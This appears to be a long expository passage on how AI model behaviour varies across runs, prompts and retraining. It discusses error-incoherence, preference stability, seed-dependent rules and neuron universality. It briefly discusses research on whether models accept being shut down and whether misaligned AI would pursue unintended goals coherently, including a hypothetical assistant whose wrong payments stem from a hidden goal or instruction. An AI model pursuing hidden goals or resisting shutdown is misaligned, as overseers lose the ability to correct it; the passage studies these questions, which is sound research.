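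According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues showed that semantic entropy detects a subset of hallucinations, including on unseen questions. It can't detect them all, because a model that repeats the same falsehood every time has a semantic entropy of zero. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) runs a "blindness test" on this kind of detector, which uses only the model's own output probabilities. The test sorts 25 answers by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither. If all 25 support a false claim, the detector finds no disagreement to flag.

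### Failing on the same tasks or on different ones

An agent that solves 27% of its tasks may solve the same ones every time, or it may have a 27% chance on each. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran an agent based on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on 107 tasks from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. The agent solved about 27% of the tasks per run. If it had the same chance on every task, we would expect it to solve about 66 tasks at least once and 2 in all three runs. It actually solved 47 at least once and 14 in all three, so its chance of success differed greatly between tasks. It solved 33 tasks in only some runs and 60 in none.

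The share of cases solved in some runs but not others can depend heavily on the model. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that look for the root cause of faults, running each three times. Replacing the model Luna with the stronger Sol increased the share of cases solved at least once by only 2–7 percentage points, but the share solved inconsistently fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. Sol's main advantage was reliably solving cases that Luna solved only some of the time.

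### Bias and variance across runs

When a question has a right answer, we can also ask how much of a model's error comes from consistent mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues measure this scatter by asking a fixed model the same question repeatedly, rather than by retraining the model as statisticians usually do. They define error-incoherence as the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same errors on every run, to 1, where all the error comes from variation between runs.

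The simplest version uses squared error. For example, a question has four options and A is right. We write an answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error is the sum of the squared differences from the right answer, which is 0 if the answer is A and 2 if it is any other option.

| Behaviour over many runs | Average answer | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
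|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform guessing | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model in the last row is by far the most reliable and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, yet it has the highest error-incoherence. If a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. A high value therefore means that averaging many runs would remove most of the error, not that the model behaves chaotically.

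High error-incoherence also doesn't rule out a stable cause. Suppose the refund assistant pays the right account in 99% of runs and the same wrong account in the other 1%. Its error-incoherence is 0.99, even if the same goal or hidden instruction causes every wrong payment.

In their main experiments, Hägele and colleagues mostly use KL divergence instead of squared error. They report the same trends with both, but the values aren't interchangeable. If a model names one option per run, uniform guessing scores 0.5 with squared error and about 0.93 with their KL formula, which penalises a near-zero probability on the right answer very heavily. They also asked the commercial models for a probability for each option instead of a single choice. A model that always gave each option 25% would have no variance, so all its error would count as bias, even though equal probabilities only indicate uncertainty.

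### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They took at least 30 samples per question. For the software tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each repair passed.

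Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. They also compared runs on the same question, because harder questions tend to need more reasoning. The longer half of the runs had about the same accuracy as the shorter half but much higher error-incoherence.

The variance on GPQA and MMLU comes partly from changes to the prompt as well as from sampling noise. For each question, the researchers used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and took three samples with each set. If a model always answered A with five of these sets and B with the other five, its error-incoherence would be 0.5 without any sampling noise. Changing the examples can't explain the whole trend, because the trend also appeared on the safety questions, where the researchers resampled the same prompt. But they left out sets of safety questions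 that had no noticeable trend, so the safety plots probably make the pattern look more uniform than it is.

The comparison within questions also doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, because a run that takes an unusual route may be both longer and more likely to end in an unusual answer. In one experiment, the researchers changed the length directly by giving the models larger reasoning budgets, which slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

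Averaging separate runs had a clearer effect. When o4-mini answered each GPQA question 320 times, averaging the answers in groups of up to 32 left the bias unchanged, while the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as expected if the runs scatter independently around a fixed tendency.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy MMLU questions and less consistent on the hardest group, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. These networks used greedy decoding, so the variance came from 4,096 different starting points, not from sampling.

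### Objections to the "hot mess" reading

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. LessWrong user RobertM disputes this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He argues that the paper uses "incoherence" in a much narrower sense than the ordinary English one. A powerful model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have very high error-incoherence, but he sees no reason to think this would stop it from pursuing harmful goals coherently.

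Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's researchers, replied that such a model would be safer because any unintended goal would differ between runs and over time. But the measure can't establish that goals vary in this way. The refund assistant with an error-incoherence of 0.99 pays the same wrong account in every failed run, and it might pursue that payment consistently throughout each one. In another reply, the paper's researchers acknowledged that they had not studied whether errors within a single transcript are consistent.

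RobertM also objects to the claim about model size, because error-incoherence in the Gemma3 models fell with size on four of five groups of MMLU questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that error-incoherence increases robustly with intelligence in two of the three kinds of evidence. But one of these is the experiment with small networks, and the other is a survey in which 11 people ranked animals, humans, institutions and AI models by intelligence or coherence. For the language models themselves, RobertM's reading seems closer to the data. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with intelligence inconsistent. They now also write "error incoherence" where the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the conference's website has only "incoherence".

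*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that error-incoherence rises with length. A long argument may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one, whichever model writes it. The rise would then be a property of the questions. The measurements could still be correct, but they would be weaker evidence about how models work.

One commenter noted that variation can be the best strategy. A good rock-paper-scissors player picks each move a third of the time, so someone comparing repeated games would see only random variation, even though the player follows a fixed policy.

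### Whether models have stable values

Questions about values usually have no agreed right answer, so bias is hard to define, but we can still ask whether a model's answers form a consistent pattern. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of about 500. They then fitted a model of choice in which each outcome x has an average value μₓ and a random spread σₓ:

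P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap in value equals the combined spread, the model should choose x in 84% of runs. The theory thus predicts variation between runs, and a 55% preference indicates a smaller gap than a 95% one. The test is whether one set of values can predict choices between many different pairs.

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) reports that the fitted values matched the choices better as models got larger. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that the pattern also held after translation into seven languages and changes in phrasing. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, asking about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted values correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices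 they had not been fitted to, and at least 88.9% in every case. For a model that chose at random, the figure would be about 50%. However, the paper's subtitle reports a gap between these values and the models' behaviour.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are more sceptical in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave five models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They varied the questions by reversing the order of the options or asking for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

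Models also compared 600 pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on preferences between long-term and short-term thinking (0.77), but almost none on attitudes to hierarchy (0.015).

*Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. In their most direct test of the paper, Khan and colleagues offered GPT-4o four levels of preference without a neutral option, and it again favoured some of the 11 countries. When they added "no preference", it chose that option in every comparison.

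These results show that the format helps determine which preference appears, but they aren't evidence of randomness, despite the paper's title. GPT-4o was perfectly consistent when it had a neutral option. In the other experiments, the researchers set the temperature to zero and averaged three runs, so sampling noise can hardly explain the differences between formats. GPT-4o may have a slight preference that shows only when it must choose, as someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee might still tell a host that either is fine. It may also have learned to answer "no preference" to questions about the value of lives without applying that neutrality to other tasks.

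Trhlik and colleagues studied this kind of dependence. They asked five models to choose between countries, for example on which has the more interesting culture, either with no task or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They repeated each query 20 times per context. The choices differed significantly in 37% of 300 comparisons between two contexts, and in 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sensitive model. The changes also had a common direction, with all five models ranking countries of the Global South higher when writing a video script than they did on average.

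In a second experiment with 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. So models seem to have some preferences that persist across contexts, but the exact rates are specific to a model in a particular context.

### Wording effects and chance

Rewording a prompt and running the same prompt again can both change a model's answer, but for different reasons. If a new wording reliably changes the probability of an answer, the model's computation responds to that wording. Two runs on the same prompt differ only because of random sampling, apart from numerical nondeterminism.

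Repeating each wording many times lets us measure both effects. Suppose the refund assistant approves a request in 90% of runs when the prompt asks "Should we grant this?" and in 50% when it asks "Should we refuse this?". With equal numbers of each, it approves 70% overall. The variance of a yes-or-no decision with probability p is p(1 − p), so

total variance = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21
average variance within a wording = (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.17
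variance between wordings = 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04

Changing the prompt's wording shifts the approval rate by 40 percentage points but explains only 19% of the variance in single decisions. Under greedy decoding, the model might always give opposite verdicts on the two prompts, and wording would then explain all of the variance.

*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) similarly splits the variance in decisions by agents that analyse simulated data. Run-to-run variation on the same dataset accounted for 26% of the variance in a single decision for the model Opus, 41% for Sol and 46% for Terra. Differences between datasets accounted for the rest. These shares are rough because each of the two conditions had only 20 datasets, but neither source was negligible.

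Averaging over runs removes most of the random variation in a model's judgments but can't make inconsistent preferences consistent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that no fixed set of dollar values can reproduce a model's average judgments. For example, if a model on average values A at $10 more than B, and B at $10 more than C, then A should be worth $20 more than C. If the model values A at only $5 more than C on average, no set of values fits all three judgments.

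### What a stable rate can tell us

The proportion of approvals over many runs can be very predictable even if nobody can predict the next verdict. An assistant that pays the wrong account in 1% of independent runs will do so about 10,000 times in a million, with a standard deviation of only about 100. This rate is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, like an atom's half-life. It belongs to the model together with its prompt, temperature and other settings. It may come from a single token where runs diverge or from small shifts in probability at many steps.

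Stability alone is weak evidence of structure, since a fair coin also lands heads at a stable rate. The spread between runs is sometimes more informative than the average. *MemCode* (2026) ran a memory system based on GPT-4o-mini six times on 1,540 questions at temperature zero. Its accuracy averaged about 78%, and the best and worst runs were only 13 questions apart. If every question had an independent 78% chance of a right answer in each run, we would expect a gap of about 41 questions. The system must therefore have been consistently right or consistently wrong on many questions.

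Finding the cause of a rate requires changing something and measuring the rate again. With 1,000 runs of the refund assistant at each setting of the return-window variable, each measured approval rate has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, so the drop from 73% to 12% could not plausibly be due to chance.

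## What changes when the model is trained again

A stable approval rate is a property of one set of weights. If the shop's engineers trained the refund assistant again on the same data, they would get different weights. The new assistant might approve different requests, or approve the same ones for another reason.

Training noise has several sources. A network starts with random weights, which training adjusts many thousands of times, each time to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. The order of the examples is also random, and some methods alter the examples or switch off parts of the network at random. Random seeds control all of this, but they don't control rounding, which depends on the order in which numbers are added, and some operations add them in whatever order the chip's cores finish. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning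 applications* (2024) describes 1,000 training runs in which one such operation was the only source of randomness, and all 1,000 networks ended up with different weights.

### How a tiny difference grows

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained 100 image classifiers for each source of noise, varying that source and fixing the others. Whether they varied the initial weights, the data order or only the rounding, the accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25 percentage points, and two networks disagreed on about 10.6% of images. Varying all the sources at once gave almost the same figures.

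They then fixed every source of variation and changed one weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the training data, the changed network's accuracy differed from the original's by 10 percentage points. Both networks finished at about 90% accuracy, but over 100 runs, this change produced roughly as much variation as any other source. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, similarly found that most of the variation remained when they fixed the initial weights and data order, leaving only the chip's nondeterminism.

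A network with a single weight w shows how this can happen. Suppose the error is (w² − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1 and w = −1, and each training step moves w downhill by 0.05 times the slope:

new w = w + 0.2w(1 − w²)

Whether a small difference between two runs changes where they end depends on where they start. Near zero, each step multiplies w by about 1.2, so runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 reach about 0.23 and −0.23 after 30 steps, and they end at 1 and −1. Runs that start at 0.500 and 0.502 are also 0.002 apart, but both end at 1.

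Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for the point in training after which the outcome no longer depends on this kind of luck. They trained an image classifier for a while, copied it, and finished training the two copies with different data orders. Then they mixed the final weights W₁ and W₂ in varying proportions:

W = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α between 0 and 1

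If the mixtures have no higher error than the two networks, the networks are linearly mode connected, which suggests that they lie in the same valley of the error landscape. A rise in error between the two networks is called a barrier. In the one-weight example, the halfway point between 1 and −1 is 0, where the error is 1, compared with 0 at either end.

When the copies split at the start of training, all but the smallest type of network had a barrier so high that some mixtures did no better than guessing. But the barrier disappeared when copies of ResNet-20, a small network, split after 3% of training, and when copies of the larger ResNet-50 split after 20%.

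In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of a single disturbance by copying a network, changing one copy slightly, and then training both identically. Changing one weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier between the copies. Disturbances of the same size had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only very large ones mattered. Contrary to what a simple theory of chaos would predict, the distance between the copies didn't grow exponentially.

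Two networks can compute the same thing and still have a barrier between them. If two neurons swap roles, the network's outputs stay the same, but averaging the weights of the swapped and unswapped versions can produce two neurons that do neither job. Kwok and colleagues therefore matched up the neurons before mixing the weights. The barriers were no lower, which suggests that the networks really do differ, although a better matching method might still remove the barriers.

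Two networks with no barrier between them can still make different decisions. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and introduced randomness only after that. Final accuracy varied nearly as much as when randomness was present from the start. Training may therefore settle into a valley early, while many of the network's individual answers are still undetermined.

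For some of the language models that Kwok and colleagues tested, longer initial training made fine-tuning less stable. Fine-tuning a heavily trained model for refund requests may therefore produce noticeably different assistants from one run to the next.

### The same accuracy with different mistakes

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained the same small image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the randomness, and tested each network on the same 10,000 images. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Answers on individual images varied far more. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly.

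Jordan split the images into two halves to test whether some of the networks were better than others or had just scored higher on these images by chance. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points, so nearly all of their advantage on the first half was due to chance.

The mistakes also behaved almost like independent coin tosses. If they were independent, we would expect 0.362 × 0.607 ≈ 22.0% of networks to get both of the images above right, and the actual figure was 21.8%. For the whole test, independence predicts

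variance of accuracy = (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

where n is the number of images and εᵢ is the share of networks that get image i wrong. This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, compared with 0.149 in the data. From the small excess, Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. Retraining changes which images the network gets wrong, but hardly changes how many.

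There are exceptions. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Large, a language model from 2018, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, the corresponding standard deviation was 2.08 points, so some runs really were better than others. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies a different property, whether one can prove that small changes to an image won't change the model's answer. Seeds that did well on one set of handwritten digits also did well on another, with a correlation of at least 0.97. For a set of Mars images, the correlation was as low as 0.31.

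For the shop, two assistants with the same accuracy could refuse different customers. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this for decisions about people. One of their datasets, COMPAS, is about whether offenders go on to reoffend. They trained 101 models on it and calculated each person's self-consistency, the chance that two of the models agree:

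self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

B is the number of models, of which B₀ predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes". With 100 models, an 80–20 split gives a self-consistency of 0.68, and an even split gives 0.49. About half of the people in the test had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was effectively 0.5, so the prediction depended almost entirely on which model was used.

These figures reflect more than the choice of seed, because each model learned from a different random resample of the data. The models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, rather than neural networks. The results show how much a prediction can depend on chance differences in training.

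Cooper and colleagues also tested a system that withholds a prediction as arbitrary when the models disagree too much. On an income dataset, nearly 40% of the withheld predictions would have been wrong, compared with 17% of single models' predictions overall.

Each of these models always gives the same prediction for the same person, which makes training noise harder to notice than the run-to-run variation of a fixed model. If the refund assistant refuses a customer because of an unlucky token, the customer may succeed by asking again, but if it refuses because of an unlucky training run, it will probably keep refusing.

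### Different rules from the same data

Retrained models can differ more on unfamiliar cases. Suppose that in the shop's training data, every late request was for a cheap item. An assistant that checks the date and one that checks the price would do equally well on similar requests, but would give different answers about an expensive jacket returned late. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data.

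To test for this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. They tested each copy on ordinary photographs, damaged versions of those photographs, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
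| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The spread in scores on pixelated images was more than 20 times the spread on ordinary ones, and a network's score on ordinary images poorly predicted its score on damaged ones. In another test, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data. The usual test before release would not have shown which copies would perform best on images from that camera.

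These differences are matters of degree, but in other cases the seed seems to determine which of two rules a model learns. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?". A model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules agree on every question in the training data, but not on "My unicorn that can sing does move". The main-clause rule gives "Does my unicorn that can sing move?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Can my unicorn that sing does move?".

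The researchers trained 80 copies of each model and tested them on sentences of the second kind. Most six-layer copies scored 100%, as the main-clause rule would, and some scored 0%, as the first-auxiliary rule would, so their average describes neither group. Three-layer copies clustered around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. These scores show which rule fits the outputs, but not how a network computes them.

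The training data also contained statements that the models only had to copy, and some of these had a structure that favoured the main-clause rule. Including more of them made that rule more likely, but some copies still learned the other one, so the seed also influenced the result. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), an earlier study of the same task, found that models trained with some seeds kept switching between rules during training and never settled on one. This instability did not show in their performance on ordinary sentences.

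Zhao and colleagues also found two separate groups among copies of a larger model. Retraining a large model 80 times would have taken too much compute, so they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights and trained the copies further on news text and multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the data were questions, one group scored near 0% because it hadn't learned to answer in the right format, while the other scored at least 25%, the rate expected from guessing. The two groups also appeared when they measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct answers, so pass-or-fail scoring didn't create the split. With more than 20% questions, or with a model three times as large, nearly all copies learned the format.

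Someone who trains only one model of each size sees a failure followed by a success. The ability can therefore seem to appear suddenly as models grow, even though the probability that a training run produces it has been rising gradually.

Chance seems to matter most when a rule is barely learnable. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) describes models that had to learn a parity rule, which depends on whether a group of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. With groups of four bits, separate runs learned the rule at almost the same time. With groups of six, only one of three runs of one model type learned it, even with the largest dataset shown.

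### Whether the same parts develop inside

Retrained models can also differ in how they produce the same answer. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of the small language model GPT-2, each started from different random weights. They ran 100 million tokens through each copy and correlated the activity of every pair of neurons across copies. Only 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they had counterparts in other copies that consistently responded to the same inputs.

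These neurons usually had a clear interpretation. Some made the next-token probabilities either more even or less even. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up study that also used five copies, found that more than 80% of universal neurons stayed universal from one stage of training to the next, and that switching them off made the model's predictions significantly worse.

The other 95–99% of neurons could still take part in shared mechanisms. As in the earlier example of a network that adds three numbers, two networks can both compute a sum but spread it over their neurons differently. Comparing neurons one at a time would miss the shared sum. To find a variable like this, a researcher would have to search each copy with an alignment map and test the candidate with swaps.

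Broader comparisons show more similarity between training runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs to an existing family of language models, so that each of five model sizes had ten runs with different random seeds. It found that performance, internal representations and the course of training were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how a small model's responses to different kinds of token develop during training, and found very similar large-scale patterns in four seeds. But two networks could have similar maps and still use different variables to reach a particular decision.

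For most models, nobody outside the developer can compare training runs, because only one trained version is available. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) adds that the available models aren't a representative sample of the models training could produce, since companies and researchers chose them for particular purposes. A mechanism found in one commercial model may be common among similar models or an accident of one training run.

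### Adding on a clock and on a pizza

Whether two networks share a mechanism can also depend on how abstractly we describe the mechanism. The best-known case is modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. On a clock face, p is 12, so 8 + 6 = 2.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two ways networks add numbers modulo p. Both start by placing each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, so its coordinates are (cos wa, sin wa). The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle.

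The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

It then gives each possible answer c a score:

cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc = cos w(a + b − c)

The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. With p = 12 and k = 1, the numbers 8 and 6 are at 240° and 180°. These angles add up to 420°, which is 60° past a full turn, the position of 2.

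The "pizza" algorithm avoids multiplying the inputs together, which is awkward for a network built mainly from weighted sums and simple cut-offs. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. The midpoint's coordinates are

x = (cos wa + cos wb)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)
y = (sin wa + sin wb)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

So the midpoint lies on a line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2, half the angle we want. The first factor can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. On a clock face, 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 both give 2, but their midpoints are at 210° and 30°, at opposite ends of the same line, like opposite slices of a pizza. The network therefore has to treat opposite slices alike, and taking absolute values does this.

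In the simplest version, the score for c is

|x cos(wc/2) + y sin(wc/2)| = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · |cos(w(a + b − c)/2)|

which is again highest for the right answer. Trained networks don't usually use this exact formula, but they can get a similar result from other absolute values. For instance,

|x| − |y| = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · (|cos θ| − |sin θ|), with θ = w(a + b)/2

and |cos θ| − |sin θ| is close to cos 2θ, which is cos w(a + b). Rotating x and y by 45° first gives an approximation of sin w(a + b) in the same way. The network can then score the answers as the clock does, and the result is roughly

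|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

This score differs from the clock's only by the first factor, which depends on how far apart the two inputs are. On a clock face, 8 and 2 are opposite, so their midpoint is the centre and the pizza algorithm has no direction to read. The clock algorithm handles 8 + 2 as easily as any other sum. The two algorithms therefore predict different logits, so they are different computations.

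### One algorithm at a higher level

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem implies that the remainders after dividing a number from 0 to 11 by 3 and by 4 together identify it, though neither does alone. For 8 + 6, the remainders modulo 3 are 2 and 0, which add up to 2, and the remainders modulo 4 are 0 and 2, which also add up to 2. The only number from 0 to 11 with a remainder of 2 in both cases is 2, so that is the answer modulo 12.

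The example networks use p = 59, which is prime and can't be split this way. But a group of neurons with frequency 15 goes through a full cycle every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 numbers. A neuron that responds strongly to some number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, so the group identifies something close to a remainder modulo 4. Other groups have different frequencies and pick out other approximate classes. Each group adds to the logits of the answers in its class, and the right answer is the one that all the groups support:

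score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

With frequency 15 alone, the right answer scores 1, but an answer that is 4 too high scores 0.994. If we add a second group with frequency 9, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1.81. More groups can widen the gap.

In the pizza network, each group's contribution also has the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, but the groups combine in the same way. If we list the numbers in steps of 4 (0, 4, 8, 12 and so on), the response of an idealised frequency-15 neuron rises and falls just once over the whole list. After this kind of relabelling, the pizza network's neurons look nearly identical to the simple neurons the theory describes.

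The argument is convincing if "the same algorithm" means the same way of combining partial answers. The clock and the pizza still differ, because only the pizza works poorly when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. As with the boundary algorithms in Alpaca, one description leaves out a detail that the other includes.

Such agreement could become trivial, since the most abstract description, "it adds modulo 59", fits every network that gets the answers right. The approximate remainder theorem is more specific. It predicts groups of neurons with regular periods, which a network that had memorised a table of answers would not need. It also predicts that removing one group would mostly narrow the gap between the right answer and its rivals, and that the new close rivals would be answers the remaining groups can barely distinguish from the right one. Researchers can test these predictions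 in every retrained copy, whichever frequencies it uses.

Whether a network learns the clock or the pizza algorithm may depend at least partly on its design. *The Clock and the Pizza* links the outcome to how readily the design lets the network multiply inputs. Modular addition also has an exact mathematical structure that limits the possible solutions, so we can't assume that retrained refund assistants would resemble each other as closely.

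### Why this model decides as it does, and why it exists

Suppose one six-layer model from the question-formation experiment turns "My unicorn that can sing does move" into "Can my unicorn that sing does move?". A good explanation is that this model moves the first auxiliary. Researchers could test this without knowing the seed, by finding the internal state that marks which auxiliary to move and changing it.

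The training questions fitted both the rule the model learned and the alternative, and with another seed the same procedure would probably have produced a model that got the sentence right. The data explain why these two rules were likely and how likely each was, but not why this copy learned one and another copy learned the other. There may be no better explanation for that than the initial weights and the order of the examples.

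The seed is a cause of the mistake in both Pearl's sense and the everyday one, because changing it could have prevented the mistake. But it acts only through the weights. Once those are fixed, knowing the training seed adds nothing to a prediction of what the model will do:

P(output | input, weights, training seed) = P(output | input, weights)

Likewise, if one copy of the refund assistant refuses late customers because of the date and another because of the price, each refusal has a real cause inside its model, even if chance decided which cause developed. Further retraining would show how often each cause develops.

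"We refused because the item was cheap" may correctly explain the decision, but a customer could reasonably object that an equally accurate assistant, trained on the same data, would have paid. The shop could train several copies with different seeds and send the cases on which they disagree to a person, much as Cooper and colleagues' system declines to decide such cases. That would catch decisions that depend on the seed, but not a mistake that every copy learns from the same data.

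## Whether high-level causes amount to choice

If a copy of the refund assistant refuses late customers because of the date, its refusals have a cause inside the model, but that alone doesn't make them choices. A thermostat turns off the boiler because of the temperature, and few people would say it chose to. Philosophers disagree about what more a choice requires and whether a language model could have it.

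### Three conditions for free will

Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes judging AI systems by the same checklist as people and animals. On his account, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: it has more than one course of action open to it.
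- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if the person would not perform the action without the state, and would still perform it with the state in other similar circumstances. In List's example, a committee member raises an arm because of an intention to vote "yes".

The refund assistant's return-window variable can pass this test under greedy decoding. The assistant approves the request only if the variable is in the "inside" state, and in that state it also approves similar requests.

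At temperature 1, neither counterfactual is strictly true, because the variable determines the verdict for only 61% of draws. List accepts that control comes in degrees, and this percentage is one way to measure it. A draw below 0.73 also passes both tests as a cause of approval, but it isn't a belief or a desire, so it doesn't add to the assistant's control.

List's practical test for causal control is to locate a system's control variables, the quantities that systematically change its behaviour when someone changes them. A system can have control in his sense if some of these variables are representations or goals, but not if they are always at the level of the algorithm. He thinks people clearly pass, because giving someone information or a motive usually changes their behaviour more effectively than intervening on their brain.

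For a neural network, the boundary between the two levels is less clear. A researcher can change the verdict by pushing the activations along one direction, which is a weighted sum of thousands of numbers. But the researcher would normally find that direction by looking for whatever represents "inside the window", and can predict the effect of pushing it only by knowing what it represents. This seems to be evidence for a representational control variable. The experiments in which changing a rhyme state changed the end of a line also support this reading, at least for the models tested.

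### Whether a complete low-level cause leaves any work

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that higher-level causes are redundant if the lower level is complete. Applied to the refund assistant, his exclusion argument goes as follows:

1. The weights, the activations and the random draw are together a complete cause of the verdict.
2. The state "inside the window" depends on the activations but isn't identical to any one pattern of them, because many patterns could carry it.
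3. An effect with a complete cause has no separate cause as well, except in unusual cases such as two assassins who fire at the same moment.
4. The state "inside the window" therefore doesn't cause the verdict.

Kim himself avoided the problem for beliefs and desires by rejecting the second step and identifying each instance of the higher-level state with whatever realizes it on that occasion.

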